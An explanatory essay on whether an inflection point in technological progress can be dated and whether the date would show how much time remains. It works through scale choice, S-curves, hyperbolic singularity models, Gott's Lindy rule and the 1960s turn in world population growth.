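# Can the inflection point of technological progress be dated, and would the date show how much time remains?

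## What is an inflection point in technological progress?

Writers on technology often picture its progress as a curve showing some measure of technology over time. An inflection point is where such a curve changes the direction of its bend. Some people hope to find one in the historical record. They believe that progress slowed for a while and then began to speed up, and that the date of the change might show where the present lies on the curve. It then seems easy to estimate how long remains before technology reaches a limit or transforms the world, though the method depends on the type of curve.

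A curve is convex where each year adds more than the last, and concave where each year adds less. In a downward turn, the curve goes from convex to concave, so growth that was accelerating starts to slow. In an upward turn, it goes from concave to convex, so growth that was slowing starts to accelerate. The table shows two imaginary technologies, A going through a downward turn and B through an upward one.

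| Year | A: level | A: added that year | B: level | B: added that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | – | 10 | – |
| 1 | 11 | 1 | 16 | 6 |
| 2 | 13 | 2 | 20 | 4 |
| 3 | 17 | 4 | 22 | 2 |
| 4 | 23 | 6 | 23 | 1 |
| 5 | 27 | 4 | 25 | 2 |
| 6 | 29 | 2 | 29 | 4 |
| 7 | 30 | 1 | 35 | 6 |

Year 4 is the inflection point for both A and B, because A's yearly gain is largest that year and B's is smallest. Neither level ever falls, and B is at its highest level yet in year 4 even though its progress is slowest then.

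The hope concerns a turn like B's, but some writers use "inflection point" for a turn like A's. In *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009), the futures researcher Anders Sandberg counted nine meanings that writers give to "technological singularity". One is the "inflexion point" of a large S-shaped curve, where acceleration gives way to slowing. So a claim that the inflection is near may mean that acceleration is about to end or about to begin.

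### The bend depends on the scale

Whether a curve is convex also depends on what is plotted on the vertical axis. If a quantity starts at 100 and grows by 3% every year, its graph is convex, but the graph of its logarithm is a straight line.

| Year | Level | Logarithm (base 10) | Logarithm of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2.000 | 0.301 |
| 25 | 209 | 2.321 | 0.366 |
| 50 | 438 | 2.642 | 0.422 |
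| 75 | 918 | 2.963 | 0.472 |
| 100 | 1,922 | 3.284 | 0.516 |

All three columns describe the same growth. The level gains 109 in the first 25 years and 1,004 in the last 25, so it is convex. The logarithm gains 0.321 every 25 years, so it is a straight line. The logarithm of the logarithm gains less in each period, so it is concave.

Rescaling can also create an inflection where there was none. Suppose a quantity starts at 100 and gains 20, 21, 22, 23, 30 and 40 in successive years. Every gain is larger than the one before, so the level is convex throughout. In percentages, the gains are 20.0, 17.5, 15.6, 14.1, 16.1 and 18.5, which shrink until year 4 and then grow. The series therefore turns upward in year 4 on a log scale but has no inflection in levels. The choice of scale matters for real series too. The percentage growth of world population peaked in the 1960s, decades before the number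 of people added each year peaked.

The general rule is short. Write x for the level, x′ for the amount it gains per year and x″ for the change in that amount. If g is any smooth rescaling, then the bend of the rescaled curve is

g(x)″ = g′(x)·x″ + g″(x)·(x′)².

The first term carries over the curvature of the original curve. The second adds the curvature of the rescaling, multiplied by the square of the yearly gain. For the logarithm, the second term is negative, and the result is convex only where x·x″ exceeds (x′)². The right order-preserving rescaling can turn any curve that always rises into any other such curve, with inflections anywhere. The shape of a plotted curve therefore can't establish an inflection point without a justification for the scale.

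The psychologist S. S. Stevens gave the classic account of how much freedom there is in choosing a scale. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by the changes that leave them just as useful. On an ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, only the order matters, so any change that preserves the order is allowed. An interval scale, such as Celsius temperature, allows a new unit and a new zero point. A ratio scale, such as length, has a true zero and allows only a new unit.

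An ordinal measure of technology has no inflection date, because rescaling that preserves the order can move the inflection anywhere. An interval scale is enough to date an inflection in the level, since changing the unit and the zero never changes the sign of x″. Dating an inflection on a log scale requires a ratio scale, because shifting the zero changes every percentage change. By Stevens's practical test, a scale is not even an interval scale if its values still serve their purpose after being squared or cubed.

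Most measures of "technology" do badly on that test because technology has no natural unit. ITIF (2013), a US think tank on technology policy, considered energy use per person as a measure but noted that it ignores efficiency. A driver uses more energy than a passenger on a high-speed train and may still arrive later. Economists prefer total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain. *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* explains that this has no obvious unit either, so analysts set it to 1.0 in an arbitrary year and calculate other years relative to that.

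Economists also have two standard ways of writing productivity into the equations. They multiply either the whole of output by it or only labour. If capital earns a third of income, the labour version equals the whole-output version raised to the power 1.5. When the whole-output index rises in a straight line, the labour index therefore follows a convex curve, for the same economy in the same years.

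This matters for a current dispute over whether productivity grows exponentially, as growth theory assumes. Philippon argued in *Additive Growth* (2022), from data for many countries and periods, that it grows in a straight line, with the size of the yearly step changing in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon found in *Is Growth Additive?* (2026) that US data favour the straight line even when the analysis starts from a low prior probability for it. An index that starts at 1 and gains 0.025 every year grows by 2.5% in its first year, by 1.25% once it has doubled after 40 years, and by 1% after 60. This is a long slowdown in percentage terms, even though the yearly gain stays the same. The evidence for additive growth is a good reason to doubt that the log scale is the natural one for productivity, but it doesn't make the level the natural scale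 either, because the labour version of the same straight line would bend upward.

### The candidate shapes

Forecasters usually fit one of a fairly small set of curves. The table gives the formula for each curve, where X is the level and t is time, and shows where the curve turns.

| Shape | Formula | Turn in the level | On a log scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | X = a + bt | None (straight) | None (concave) |
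| Exponential | X = X₀·e^(kt) | None (convex) | None (straight) |
| Hyperbolic | X = C/(T − t) | None (convex) | None (convex) |
| Logistic | X = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − m))) | Downward, at half of K | None (concave) |
| Gompertz | X = K·e^(−b·e^(−ct)) | Downward, at 37% of K | None (concave) |
| Chain of S-curves | Sum of logistic curves with later and later midpoints m | Downward and upward in alternation, if the curves are far enough apart | Both, at other dates |
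| Steep at both ends | X = tan(t), for t between −π/2 and π/2 | Upward, at t = 0 | Upward, at t = π/4 (no logarithm exists before t = 0) |

Linear growth adds the same amount every year, and exponential growth adds the same percentage. In hyperbolic growth the percentage rises with the level, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date T, the singularity date. The philosopher Toby Ord treats all three as cases of one equation in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper on AI systems that help to build better AI systems. The yearly gain is k·X^r, where X is the level and k and r are constants. Growth is linear when r = 0, exponential when r = 1, and hyperbolic when r is above 1. The infinity need not be taken literally, and Ord treats the singularity date as a point before which something outside the model must begin to determine growth.

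Growth becomes hyperbolic rather than exponential when the power in the growth equation is even slightly above 1. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) found that a power of 1 + 1/n, starting from a level of 1, puts the singularity at t = n. A power of 2 therefore reaches infinity at t = 1, and a power of 1.01 at t = 100. Growth can also be faster than any exponential without reaching infinity at a finite date, as Ord shows for a yearly gain of X·log(X). Some real series may be growing faster than exponentially. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that the doubling times of information technology have been shrinking, which would make the curve convex even on a log scale.

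None of these curves has an inflection point. For the power-law equation, the change in the yearly gain is k²·r·X^(2r−1). Its sign depends only on r, and r is constant, so the curve always bends the same way.

S-curves do have an inflection point, but growth slows after it. Sandberg motivates the logistic curve by suggesting that nature may hold a finite stock of useful facts. The yearly gain in knowledge is then proportional both to what people know and to what they have left to discover, so it is greatest at the halfway mark. Sandberg noted in an earlier mailing list post, *Re: Singularity: Generation gap* (1997), that such a curve can look exponential just before its inflection point, and that the model leaves open whether the curve there is "a gentle slope, or a wild near-vertical".

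The Gompertz curve is an asymmetric S-curve. Its inflection point is at 37% of its ceiling, rather than at half as in the logistic curve, and it takes longer to climb after that point than before it. Which curve to use is an empirical question. The review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a comparison in which the Gompertz curve forecast fuel cell technology better than the logistic curve did.

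Upward turns appear only in the last two shapes. In a chain of S-curves, progress slows as one technology approaches its limit, then a successor takes over. Each handover can produce an upward turn, so the curve may have many of them, each followed by another downward turn. It may also have none, because if successors arrive early enough, the combined curve rises smoothly and the individual S-curves can't be seen in it. Sandberg reports that in 1975 Meyer and Vallée saw technological growth as probably hyperbolic overall and made up of smaller logistic curves for individual technologies. A single upward turn in a chain marks one handover and does not show how many more will come.

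The curve that is steep at both ends and flat in the middle best fits the hope of dating an inflection point and working out how much time remains, because it has exactly one upward turn and an end point. It comes from a toy model in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, where Moravec (1999) assumed that humans add to world knowledge W at a steady rate of 1 and that computers add to it in proportion to total computing power. If the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to W, total computing power is W². The yearly gain in knowledge is then 1 + W², and the solution is W = tan(t), with a singularity at t = π/2.

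The upward turn at t = 0 only looks like what the hope requires, because it depends on the half of the curve before that date, which is a by-product of the algebra and doesn't describe any real history. W is negative there, and the formula has computing power falling from infinity to zero as the years pass. Moravec was interested in the singularity at the other end of the curve. From t = 0 onward, where the formula makes sense, the level is convex throughout and has no turn.

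On a log scale, the sensible half of the curve does have an inflection point. The percentage growth rate of W is proportional to 1/W + W, which falls until W = 1 and rises afterwards. W reaches 1 at t = π/4, halfway between the start and the singularity, when computers contribute as much as humans do. This is about the best case one can make for a meaningful upward turn, with an old source of progress that fades in percentage terms and a self-reinforcing new one that equals it at the turn. The turn appears only in the percentage growth rate, and only if the model is right.

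More generally, if the yearly gain depends on the level alone, a curve can turn upward only if the gain first shrinks as the level rises and then grows. Anyone who proposes an upward turn needs to explain why progress would have behaved this way.

### Level, pace and acceleration

Talk of progress "slowing" or "speeding up" conflates three quantities: the level, which is how advanced technology is; the pace, which is how much the level gains in a year; and acceleration, which is how much the pace changes from year to year. An inflection point in the level occurs where acceleration changes sign. The pace is at its lowest at an upward turn and at its highest at a downward turn. Because people also quote the pace as a percentage of the level, "progress is accelerating" can mean that each year adds more than the last or, much more strongly, that each year adds a larger percentage.

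Readers can make mistakes when they take a graph of the pace of progress for a graph of its level. In *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, Tankwa (2026) warns against treating cumulative stocks and annual additions as interchangeable, and adds that levels, logarithms and growth rates imply different notions of speed. For example, if the total number of solar panels in a country follows a logistic curve, its graph has one inflection, a downward turn at half the ceiling. The graph of panels added each year is then a bell with two inflections. One of these is an upward turn, which comes when the total has reached 79% of the ceiling. Additions are still falling at that point, though less steeply than before, so growth is not speeding up.

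### What a take-off measure must supply

A take-off is the start of a lasting rise in the growth rate of technology or output, and it need not be an inflection. The economist Robin Hanson, whose work Sandberg summarises, fitted a few exponential growth modes to gross world product, the total output of the world economy. Output doubled every 909 years in the farming mode and every 6.3 years in the industrial mode. On a log scale, this looks like a straight line, a short convex stretch and then a much steeper straight line. Growth took off, but there is no upward turn by the strict definition because no concave stretch comes before the bend.

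To show a take-off beginning, a statistic needs a unit in which equal steps, or equal percentages, mean the same thing throughout the record. Otherwise the bend may be an artifact of the scale. The record must also be long enough to include the slowdown before the upward turn. A series that begins after the low point is only convex, as are exponential growth, hyperbolic growth and the lower half of a logistic curve, and convexity alone doesn't show that a turn took place.

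The hardest requirement to meet is a link between the statistic and the outcome being forecast. Computing power has a clear unit and decades of data, but ITIF notes that its relationship to economic value is "far from linear". A nonlinear relationship rescales the curve, which can create, move or remove an inflection point. An inflection point in computing power could therefore fall decades away from the corresponding one in the economy, or have no counterpart there.

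## How much time would a dated inflection say remains?

Even with a good measure of technology and an agreed date for its inflection point, a forecaster can't tell how much time remains without knowing the shape of the curve and, for most shapes, when it began. The table applies each shape to an imaginary technology whose curve starts in year 0 and reaches its inflection point in year 100.

| Shape | What happens in year 0 | Turn in year 100 | End | Years from turn to end |
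|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | Level reaches 10% of the ceiling | Downward | 90% of the ceiling, in year 200 | 100 |
| Gompertz | Level reaches 10% of the ceiling | Downward | 90% of the ceiling, in year 370 | 270 |
| Tangent or logit | Curve begins, rising vertically | Upward | Curve becomes vertical, in year 200 | 100 |
| Cubic | Level is zero | Upward | None | No answer |

### S-curves

A logistic curve never quite touches zero or its ceiling, so its start and end are a matter of definition. Forecasters often use 10% and 90% of the ceiling. The curve reaches a share p of its ceiling at

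t = m + ln(p/(1 − p))/r,

where m is the year of the turn and r sets the steepness. The logarithm is −2.197 for a share of 10% and +2.197 for a share of 90%, so the two dates are equally far from the turn. If the curve takes 100 years to get from 10% to the turn, it needs another 100 to reach 90%. The forecaster doesn't have to know the ceiling in advance, because the level at the turn is half of it. The start is then the year in which the level was a fifth of what it was at the turn.

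The time remaining depends heavily on how the start and end of the growth are defined. On the same curve, the level reaches 90% of the ceiling 100 years after the inflection, but 99% only after 209 years. If year 0 is instead the year in which the level reached 1% of the ceiling, the curve is steeper and the level reaches 90% in year 148, 48 years after the inflection.

A Gompertz curve reaches a share p of its ceiling at t = m − ln(−ln p)/c, where m is the date of the inflection and c sets the steepness. It passes 10% at 0.834/c years before the inflection and 90% at 2.250/c years after it. The second interval is 2.70 times the first, so if the rise from 10% to the inflection took 100 years, the rise from there to 90% would take about 270. On a logistic curve, which is symmetric, it would take another 100. Two forecasters who agree on the dates of the 10% point and the inflection can therefore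 differ by about 170 years on when progress reaches 90%, if one uses a logistic curve and the other a Gompertz.

Growth slows after the inflection point on both curves, so the time remaining is the time until growth has nearly stopped. Forecasting a transformation would require a curve on which growth speeds up.

### Curves that turn upward

Moravec's tangent curve, stretched to fit the example, is X = tan(π(t − 100)/200), which is vertical in years 0 and 200. The logit curve, X = ln(t/(200 − t)), is a logistic curve with its axes swapped. It rises at a rate of 1/t + 1/(200 − t) per year, or 0.105 in year 10, 0.020 in year 100 and 0.105 in year 190. Each curve has its inflection midway between its vertical ends, so an inflection in year 100 means the curve becomes vertical in year 200.

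This result comes entirely from the symmetry. Suppose the yearly gain is a/t + b/(T − t), where T is the year of the vertical end, and a and b are the weights of the early, fading source of growth and the late, rising one. The turn comes when the gain is smallest, which is when the ratio of time remaining to time elapsed is √(b/a). If the turn is in year 100 and the weights are equal, the end comes in year 200. If the late source has four times the weight of the early one, the end comes in year 300, and if it has a quarter of the weight, in year 150. Doubling the time from start to turn assumes that the two sources are equally strong, and a date for the turn is no evidence of that.

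A cubic curve such as X = (t − 100)³ + 100³ also has one upward turn, in year 100. It then rises forever without becoming vertical or approaching a ceiling, so knowing the date of the turn would not show how much time remains.

It would be hard to tell a cubic from a tangent in time for the difference to be useful. Near its midpoint, tan(x) is almost exactly x + x³/3, which is a cubic. Suppose both curves pass through the turn in year 100 at the same slope, and the tangent becomes vertical in year 200. The cubic is only 0.1% below the tangent in year 120 and 5% below it in year 150, halfway to the supposed end. Few measures of technology are accurate to 5%, so even then a forecaster could not say whether the vertical end was 50 years away or did not exist.

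### Errors in the dates

For any symmetrical curve, the rule is

end = 2 × turn − start.

An error in the turn therefore moves the end by twice as much. If the turn was in year 110 rather than 100, the end moves from year 200 to 220, and someone living in year 150 has 70 years remaining instead of 50. An error in the start moves the end by the same amount in the opposite direction, so a start in year 20 rather than year 0 moves the end to year 180. If the errors are independent, with standard errors of 10 years for the turn and 20 for the start, the standard error of the end is √(20² + 20²), or about 28 years.

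The Gompertz curve is more sensitive to errors in the turn. Its 90% date is 3.7 × turn − 2.7 × start, so a ten-year error in the turn moves that date by 37 years. These figures hold only if the curve's shape is right.

### Hyperbolic growth

A hyperbola has no inflection to date, so its time remaining comes from the current growth rate instead. One way to write its growth equation is

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B),

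where y is the level, s is a constant and B, which is above zero, measures how strongly growth responds to the level. The percentage growth rate is g = s·y^B. Rearranging the equation and adding up the time from the present level y₀ to infinity gives y₀^(−B)/(s·B), which equals

time remaining = 1/(B·g).

At 2% growth, the singularity is 50 years away if B = 1, 100 years away if B = 0.5, and 500 years away if B = 0.1.

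The best-known estimate of B for the world economy is by David Roodman, then at the funder Open Philanthropy. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), he added random shocks to this equation and fitted it to gross world product since 10,000 BCE. He found B = 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, and a median singularity date of 2047. In a plainer account, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), he gives a 95% confidence range of 16 years either side of that median.

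That range reflects only uncertainty in the fitted numbers, not how far random shocks could move the date or the possibility that the equation is wrong. Recent growth is some sign that the equation is wrong. Output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing about 3.6% a year. With B = 0.55, the simple formula then gives 50 years from 2019, or a date near 2069. For the formula to give 2047, growth in 2019 would have had to be about 6.5%. Roodman likewise reports that growth since 1990 has been slower than the model predicts from earlier history.

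An older forecast of this kind has already failed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted an equation to some 2,000 years of world population data and, apparently as a joke, dated the singularity to Friday, 13 November 2026. The equation failed within a decade of publication. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

### Time until what?

Some of the curves above give the time left until a ceiling, and others give the time left until a singularity. Most people who ask how much time remains probably want to know instead when technology will reach a specific capability, such as an AI system that can do any job a person can.

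The time until technology reaches a given capability depends on where that capability sits on the curve. On the logistic curve in the example, technology reaches a capability at 25% of the ceiling in year 50, well before the turn, and one at 75% in year 150. It never reaches a capability above the ceiling. The date of the turn isn't enough to determine which case applies. That also requires placing the capability on the same scale as the measure of progress.

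Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, gives separate dates for a "weak" singularity, when machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, and a "strong" one, when machine intelligence goes to infinity in finite time. In his illustration, AI improves as fast as processors, doubling every 18 months, and humans start 100 times ahead. AI catches up after about 10 years. It then takes over its own engineering, growth becomes hyperbolic with B = 1, and the strong singularity follows 2.2 years later. If humans started 1,000 times ahead, both dates would be five years later.

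The 10-year figure depends on a growth rate and a guess at the size of the gap. The 2.2-year figure depends on the value of B after AI takes over, which Kendiukhov concedes can't be estimated from the growth seen so far, because that growth fits any value equally well.

A singularity date can even disappear while the time to reach a given capability hardly changes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a model by Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, in which AI researchers run on the computers they improve. Each doubling of computer speed takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, and the total approaches four years, when speed becomes infinite. The paper also shows that no singularity is possible if each round of improvement takes at least some minimum time. If no doubling can take less than a month, computers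 still become about a thousand times faster after 4.3 years, compared with 4.0 years without that minimum.

### A rule that needs no curve

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a way to estimate time remaining without a curve in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). He had first used it in 1969 at the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He assumed that his visit fell at a random moment in the Wall's whole life, so there was a 50% chance that between a quarter and three quarters of that life was over. In that case, the Wall's future would be between a third and three times as long as its past. Gott therefore gave the Wall between 2⅔ and 24 more years, at 50% confidence. It fell 20 years later.

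For 95% confidence, the same reasoning gives a future between 1/39 and 39 times the past. The chance that the future lasts at least Y times as long as the past is 1/(1 + Y). Setting Y to 1 gives a chance of one half, so the median time remaining equals the time elapsed. People also call this Lindy's law, a name the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot took from an anecdote about how long comedians' careers last.

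Under Gott's rule, a trend that began in year 0 and is still going in year 100 has a median of 100 years remaining, with a 50% range of 33 to 300 years and a 95% range of 2.6 to 3,900. A symmetrical curve that turns in year 100 also leaves 100 years at that point. If the trend is still going in year 150, the curve leaves 50 years, while Gott's rule gives a median of 150, because each year the trend survives adds a year to its median time remaining.

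Gott has tested his rule on large groups, including 313 world leaders who were in power on the day his original paper appeared (Gott 2007, *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*). The 95% range was right for 295 of them and wrong for 17, with one case still open. But the ranges are so wide that even a rule that passes such a test is little help in predicting any one case. For human spaceflight, which was 32 years old in 1993, the rule gave a range of 10 months to 1,248 more years.

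Toby Ord (2023) explains in *The Lindy Effect* how the rule can pass these tests and still predict badly. He imagines estimating, in each year of every person's life, that they have as many years left as they have already lived. Half of the estimates turn out too high and half too low, whatever the pattern of lifespans. But they are far too low for children and far too high for the old. Estimates from an actuary's table are also too high as often as too low, and they are much more accurate.

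The physicist Carlton Caves went further and argued that Gott's reasoning is wrong. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) accepts the rule for something known to be in progress whose age is unknown. But Gott knew when the Wall went up, and once an observer knows the age, assuming a random moment of observation adds no information. The observer should keep whatever they already believed about how long such things last and rule out the durations that have already passed. For a woman celebrating her 50th birthday, Gott's rule gives a one in three chance of living past 150, which nobody believes because we know roughly how long people live. Caves concludes that the rule is a valid forecast only where there is no known time scale, which he thinks has to be judged case by case.

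The rule can also be justified without assuming that we observe at a random moment. Ord considers something with a constant but unknown chance of ending each year, with every value up to some maximum equally likely at first. Long survival is evidence that the chance is low, and in the long run the median time remaining approaches the time elapsed. This seems to be the better argument for using the rule on a trend. It fails if the yearly chance has a known minimum above zero, because longer survival then eventually stops adding much to the estimated time remaining.

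### Applying the rule to AI

In May 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander applied Lindy's law to AI progress in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He dated the start of the current trend to 2019, about seven years earlier, and so expected it to last about seven more. This gave a 1 − 7/9, or 22%, chance that the trend would end within two years. Alexander offered this as a default for people who regard AI as a complete mystery, and said that it is better to understand the process behind the trend. He admitted that the start date is somewhat arbitrary and that he didn't know what his assumed distribution would mean for AI.

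The choice of distribution matters more than the start date. Moving the start to 2017, which Alexander also mentions, lowers the chance only from 22% to 18%. Alexander writes that the trend should continue for seven more years "on average", but the 22% comes from the version of the law in which seven years is the median. Ord shows that the mean and the median can't both equal the time elapsed. He also describes a model in which a thing's robustness drifts up and down at random until it falls too low. In that model, the median time remaining is three times the time elapsed. The table gives the results of all three versions for a trend that is seven years old.

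| Version of the law | Median time remaining | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time remaining equals time elapsed | 2.9 years | 40% |
| Median time remaining equals time elapsed | 7 years | 22% |
| Median time remaining is three times the time elapsed | 21 years | 12% |

The median version is the best supported of the three because it follows from both Gott's argument and Ord's unknown yearly chance. But we can't tell from a seven-year-old trend which version applies to it.

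The end of a trend is also less clear than the closing night of a Broadway play, because someone has to decide that the slope has changed. Alexander's rule gives the time until a trend "changes shape", which could mean speeding up. So even if the 22% is right, it is the chance of any change in shape, not specifically of a slowdown. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a related post, applies the same law to the arrival of the next idea as revolutionary as transformers, the design behind today's language models. Transformers are nine years old, so the next such idea should be about nine years away. It might end the current trend or keep it going.

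Gott would not use his rule at a wedding to estimate how long the marriage will last, because the guests are there to see it begin. The same objection applies to anyone who asks how long a trend will last because it seems to have just taken off. They are also observing at a special moment, and the rule will make the time remaining look short because little time has elapsed.

AI is not a complete mystery either. Alexander notes that forecasters who study it in detail think developers can keep scaling up at the current rate for another few years by building more data centres and the like. That estimate depends on what companies can build and pay for, and would be the same however long the trend had already lasted.

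## Did progress turn in the 1960s?

World population is the closest substitute for a long record of technology, because until about 1800 better tools and crops mostly increased the population rather than income per person. A population count also has a true zero and an undisputed unit, so its turning points don't depend on how someone built an index. Population growth sped up for centuries, peaked in the 1960s as a percentage rate, and has slowed since. Growth in world output and in productivity slowed at about the same time or a little later. The 1960s are therefore the obvious period to search for an inflection point, and a good one for testing whether finding it would have shown how much time remained.

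### Von Foerster's formula

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, which produces a logistic curve. The three engineers thought humans might be different, because people who can communicate can form coalitions against nature, and a bigger coalition may do better. So they let the growth rate rise with the number of people and fitted the result to their data by least squares:

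N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. The formula typically differed from the data by about 7%. In the notation above for hyperbolic growth, B is about 1.01, so the growth rate is almost exactly proportional to population.

The date came with an error of 5.5 years either way, which is too large to identify a particular day, although the fraction 0.87 of a year does fall in mid-November. The 13th was von Foerster's birthday, the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. The 5.5 years also cover only the scatter of the data around the curve, not the chance that the curve was wrong.

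The date has now passed, and about 8.3 billion people are alive. The table compares the formula's values with the actual mid-year populations.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Yearly growth implied by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1974 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 1.9% |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 2.5% |
| 1999 | 6.8 | 6.0 | 3.6% |
| 2011 | 12.0 | 7.0 | 6.4% |
| 2022 | 41.6 | 8.0 | 23% |
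| 2026 | 479 | 8.3 | 268% |

The formula predicted population accurately for a long time. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that it began to lose accuracy only around 1993, and Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, also found it accurate until the 1990s.

The growth rates had diverged much earlier. Between 1960 and 1974 the real population grew by about 2.1% a year, compared with 1.7% under the formula. Between 1974 and 1987 it grew by 1.7% a year, compared with 2.2% under the formula. These opposite errors roughly cancelled out in the total until the early 1990s, so anyone who checked only the total would still have found the formula accurate some 30 years after population growth had peaked.

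Von Foerster and colleagues did not think the growth had to continue. They proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. The global birth rate has since fallen by roughly half, as Shendruk notes, mostly without any such mechanism. Cohen concludes that von Foerster didn't allow for people choosing to have fewer children.

### One slowdown, two dates

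The year in which world population growth peaked depends on the data. Roodman gives 2.1% in 1968. Our World in Data gives 2.3% in 1963, and Statistics Times, a site that tabulates UN figures, gives 2.28% in the same year. Five years is a small difference for a world total, but hardly any series in this field has better data.

The number of people added each year kept rising after that and peaked in 1990 at almost 93.7 million, according to Statistics Times, whose figures come from the UN's 2024 revision. The inflection point of world population was therefore 1963 on a log scale and 1990 on a linear scale. The yearly addition is the growth rate multiplied by the population, and for 27 years the population rose faster than the rate fell. In 1963 the world added 2.28% of 3.2 billion, or 73 million people. In 1990 it added 1.8% of 5.3 billion. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) gives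 a growth rate of 0.83% and a population of 8.3 billion for 2026, which comes to 69 million more people.

With today's growth rate and von Foerster's value of B, the formula for time remaining on a hyperbola moves the singularity to the 2140s. The date will keep moving later as long as growth keeps slowing.

World population also allows a rare test of the S-curve rules, because it has already passed its inflection point. It reached that point in 1990, at 5.3 billion. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, which would put the ceiling at 10.6 billion. The United Nations (2024) expects a peak of around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, so the rule's estimate of the ceiling is close.

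A symmetrical curve gives a poor estimate of the time remaining. Population passed a tenth of that ceiling in the early 1800s, roughly 180 years before the turn, so the curve would reach nine tenths about 180 years after it, around 2170. The UN projects that population will pass that level in the late 2040s. If the projections are right, a forecaster in 1990 who had the exact date of the turn, nearly the right ceiling and two centuries of data would still have overestimated the time remaining by a factor of three.

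### Yakovenko's re-analysis

In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), the physicist Victor Yakovenko refits the hyperbola with data up to 2023. He plots one divided by the population, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line that reaches zero at the singularity date. He finds that no single line fits the whole record. Population growth was roughly exponential from 10,000 to 3000 BCE and then gradually became faster than exponential. The plot bends around 1693, where its slope becomes about four times as steep. The population follows the steeper hyperbola only from about 1700, and that hyperbola puts the singularity in 2030, four years after von Foerster's date. Yakovenko attributes the bend to the start of the Industrial Revolution and the move to fossil fuels.

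After 2000, on his account, the data pull away from the line. He deals with this by changing the formula to

N = C / √((2030 − t)² + 32²),

where C is 263 billion person-years. Long before 2030 the 32 hardly matters, and the curve is the old hyperbola. Close to 2030 the 32 takes over, and the curve reaches a peak of 8.23 billion instead of going to infinity. Afterwards it comes down as steeply as it went up, to 5.8 billion in 2062.

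He expects a peak because a hyperbola needs ever shorter growth times, and a population's growth time can't shrink far below a human lifespan. In his fit, the shortest growth time is 64 years. He argues by analogy with physics, where scaling laws break down once they reach the size of the smallest parts. This would explain why the hyperbola had to end at some point, but it leaves out people's decisions to have fewer children. I think that is a real weakness, because a forecaster would need to predict the fall in fertility.

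World population is already growing faster than Yakovenko's curve predicts. He used World Bank data, which run slightly below the UN's and give 8.06 billion for 2023. Adding 69 million a year for three years gives about 8.27 billion in 2026, which is above the peak his curve reaches four years later. His formula also implies growth of about 0.4% in 2026, half the actual rate.

The date of the departure is doubtful too. With Yakovenko's own numbers, the pure hyperbola gives 3.5 billion people for 1960, when there were 3.0 billion, and 8.3 billion for 1999, when there were 6.0 billion. So the population was well below the hyperbola before 2000. His graph plots the reciprocal of the population, which helps reveal a hyperbola but makes its end hard to see. Both gaps are only about 0.05 high on an axis that runs up to 1.7, the value for 1700.

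Other forecasts of the peak are far from his. An economic model by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and a colleague has population peaking at 9 billion in 2056, according to a Chinese news report, 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026). These two dates and the UN's span more than 50 years. Demographers have known for decades that population growth turned in the 1960s, but that hasn't settled when growth will stop.

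### Alexander's argument about the world economy

Infinite population was never likely. Infinite output, or at least output rising fast enough to look infinite, is a more serious idea, but Scott Alexander argued in 2019 that this prospect also ended in the 1960s.

1. From the Stone Age until about 1960, the world economy took less and less time to double, on a trend that pointed to infinity in the early 21st century.
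2. The engine was population. Each person has some chance of making a discovery, discoveries let the land feed more people, and more people make more discoveries.
3. Around 1960 the engine failed, because extra resources stopped turning into extra people.
4. Doubling times then stopped falling, and the economy has grown at a fairly steady rate since.
5. AI could restart the engine, because it would let people turn money into researchers again.

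The first two steps are linked because population can grow only as fast as productivity when nearly everyone lives at subsistence. Alexander illustrates the result with a population of 100 million in the year 1 and a first doubling that takes 1,000 years. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, all the doublings together take 2,000 years, and the population is infinite by about the year 2000.

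He gives two reasons for the third step. Women can have children only so fast, so population growth has a biological limit however rich the world gets. And long before they came near that limit, couples began to have fewer children than they could afford. Machines made up for some of the missing workers, as when a tractor does the work of many farmhands, but they didn't invent anything, so more output no longer led to more ideas. An AI system that does research would restore that link, and on this view it wouldn't need to be much smarter than a person, so long as more money buys more of it.

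Alexander's graph is weaker evidence than it looks. He plotted doubling times against years before 2020, with both axes on a log scale, and measuring from 2020 stretches out the most recent points. When one reader replotted the data with 2050 or 2100 as the end date, a straight line passed close to the recent points as well. Alexander also left out the periods when output shrank.

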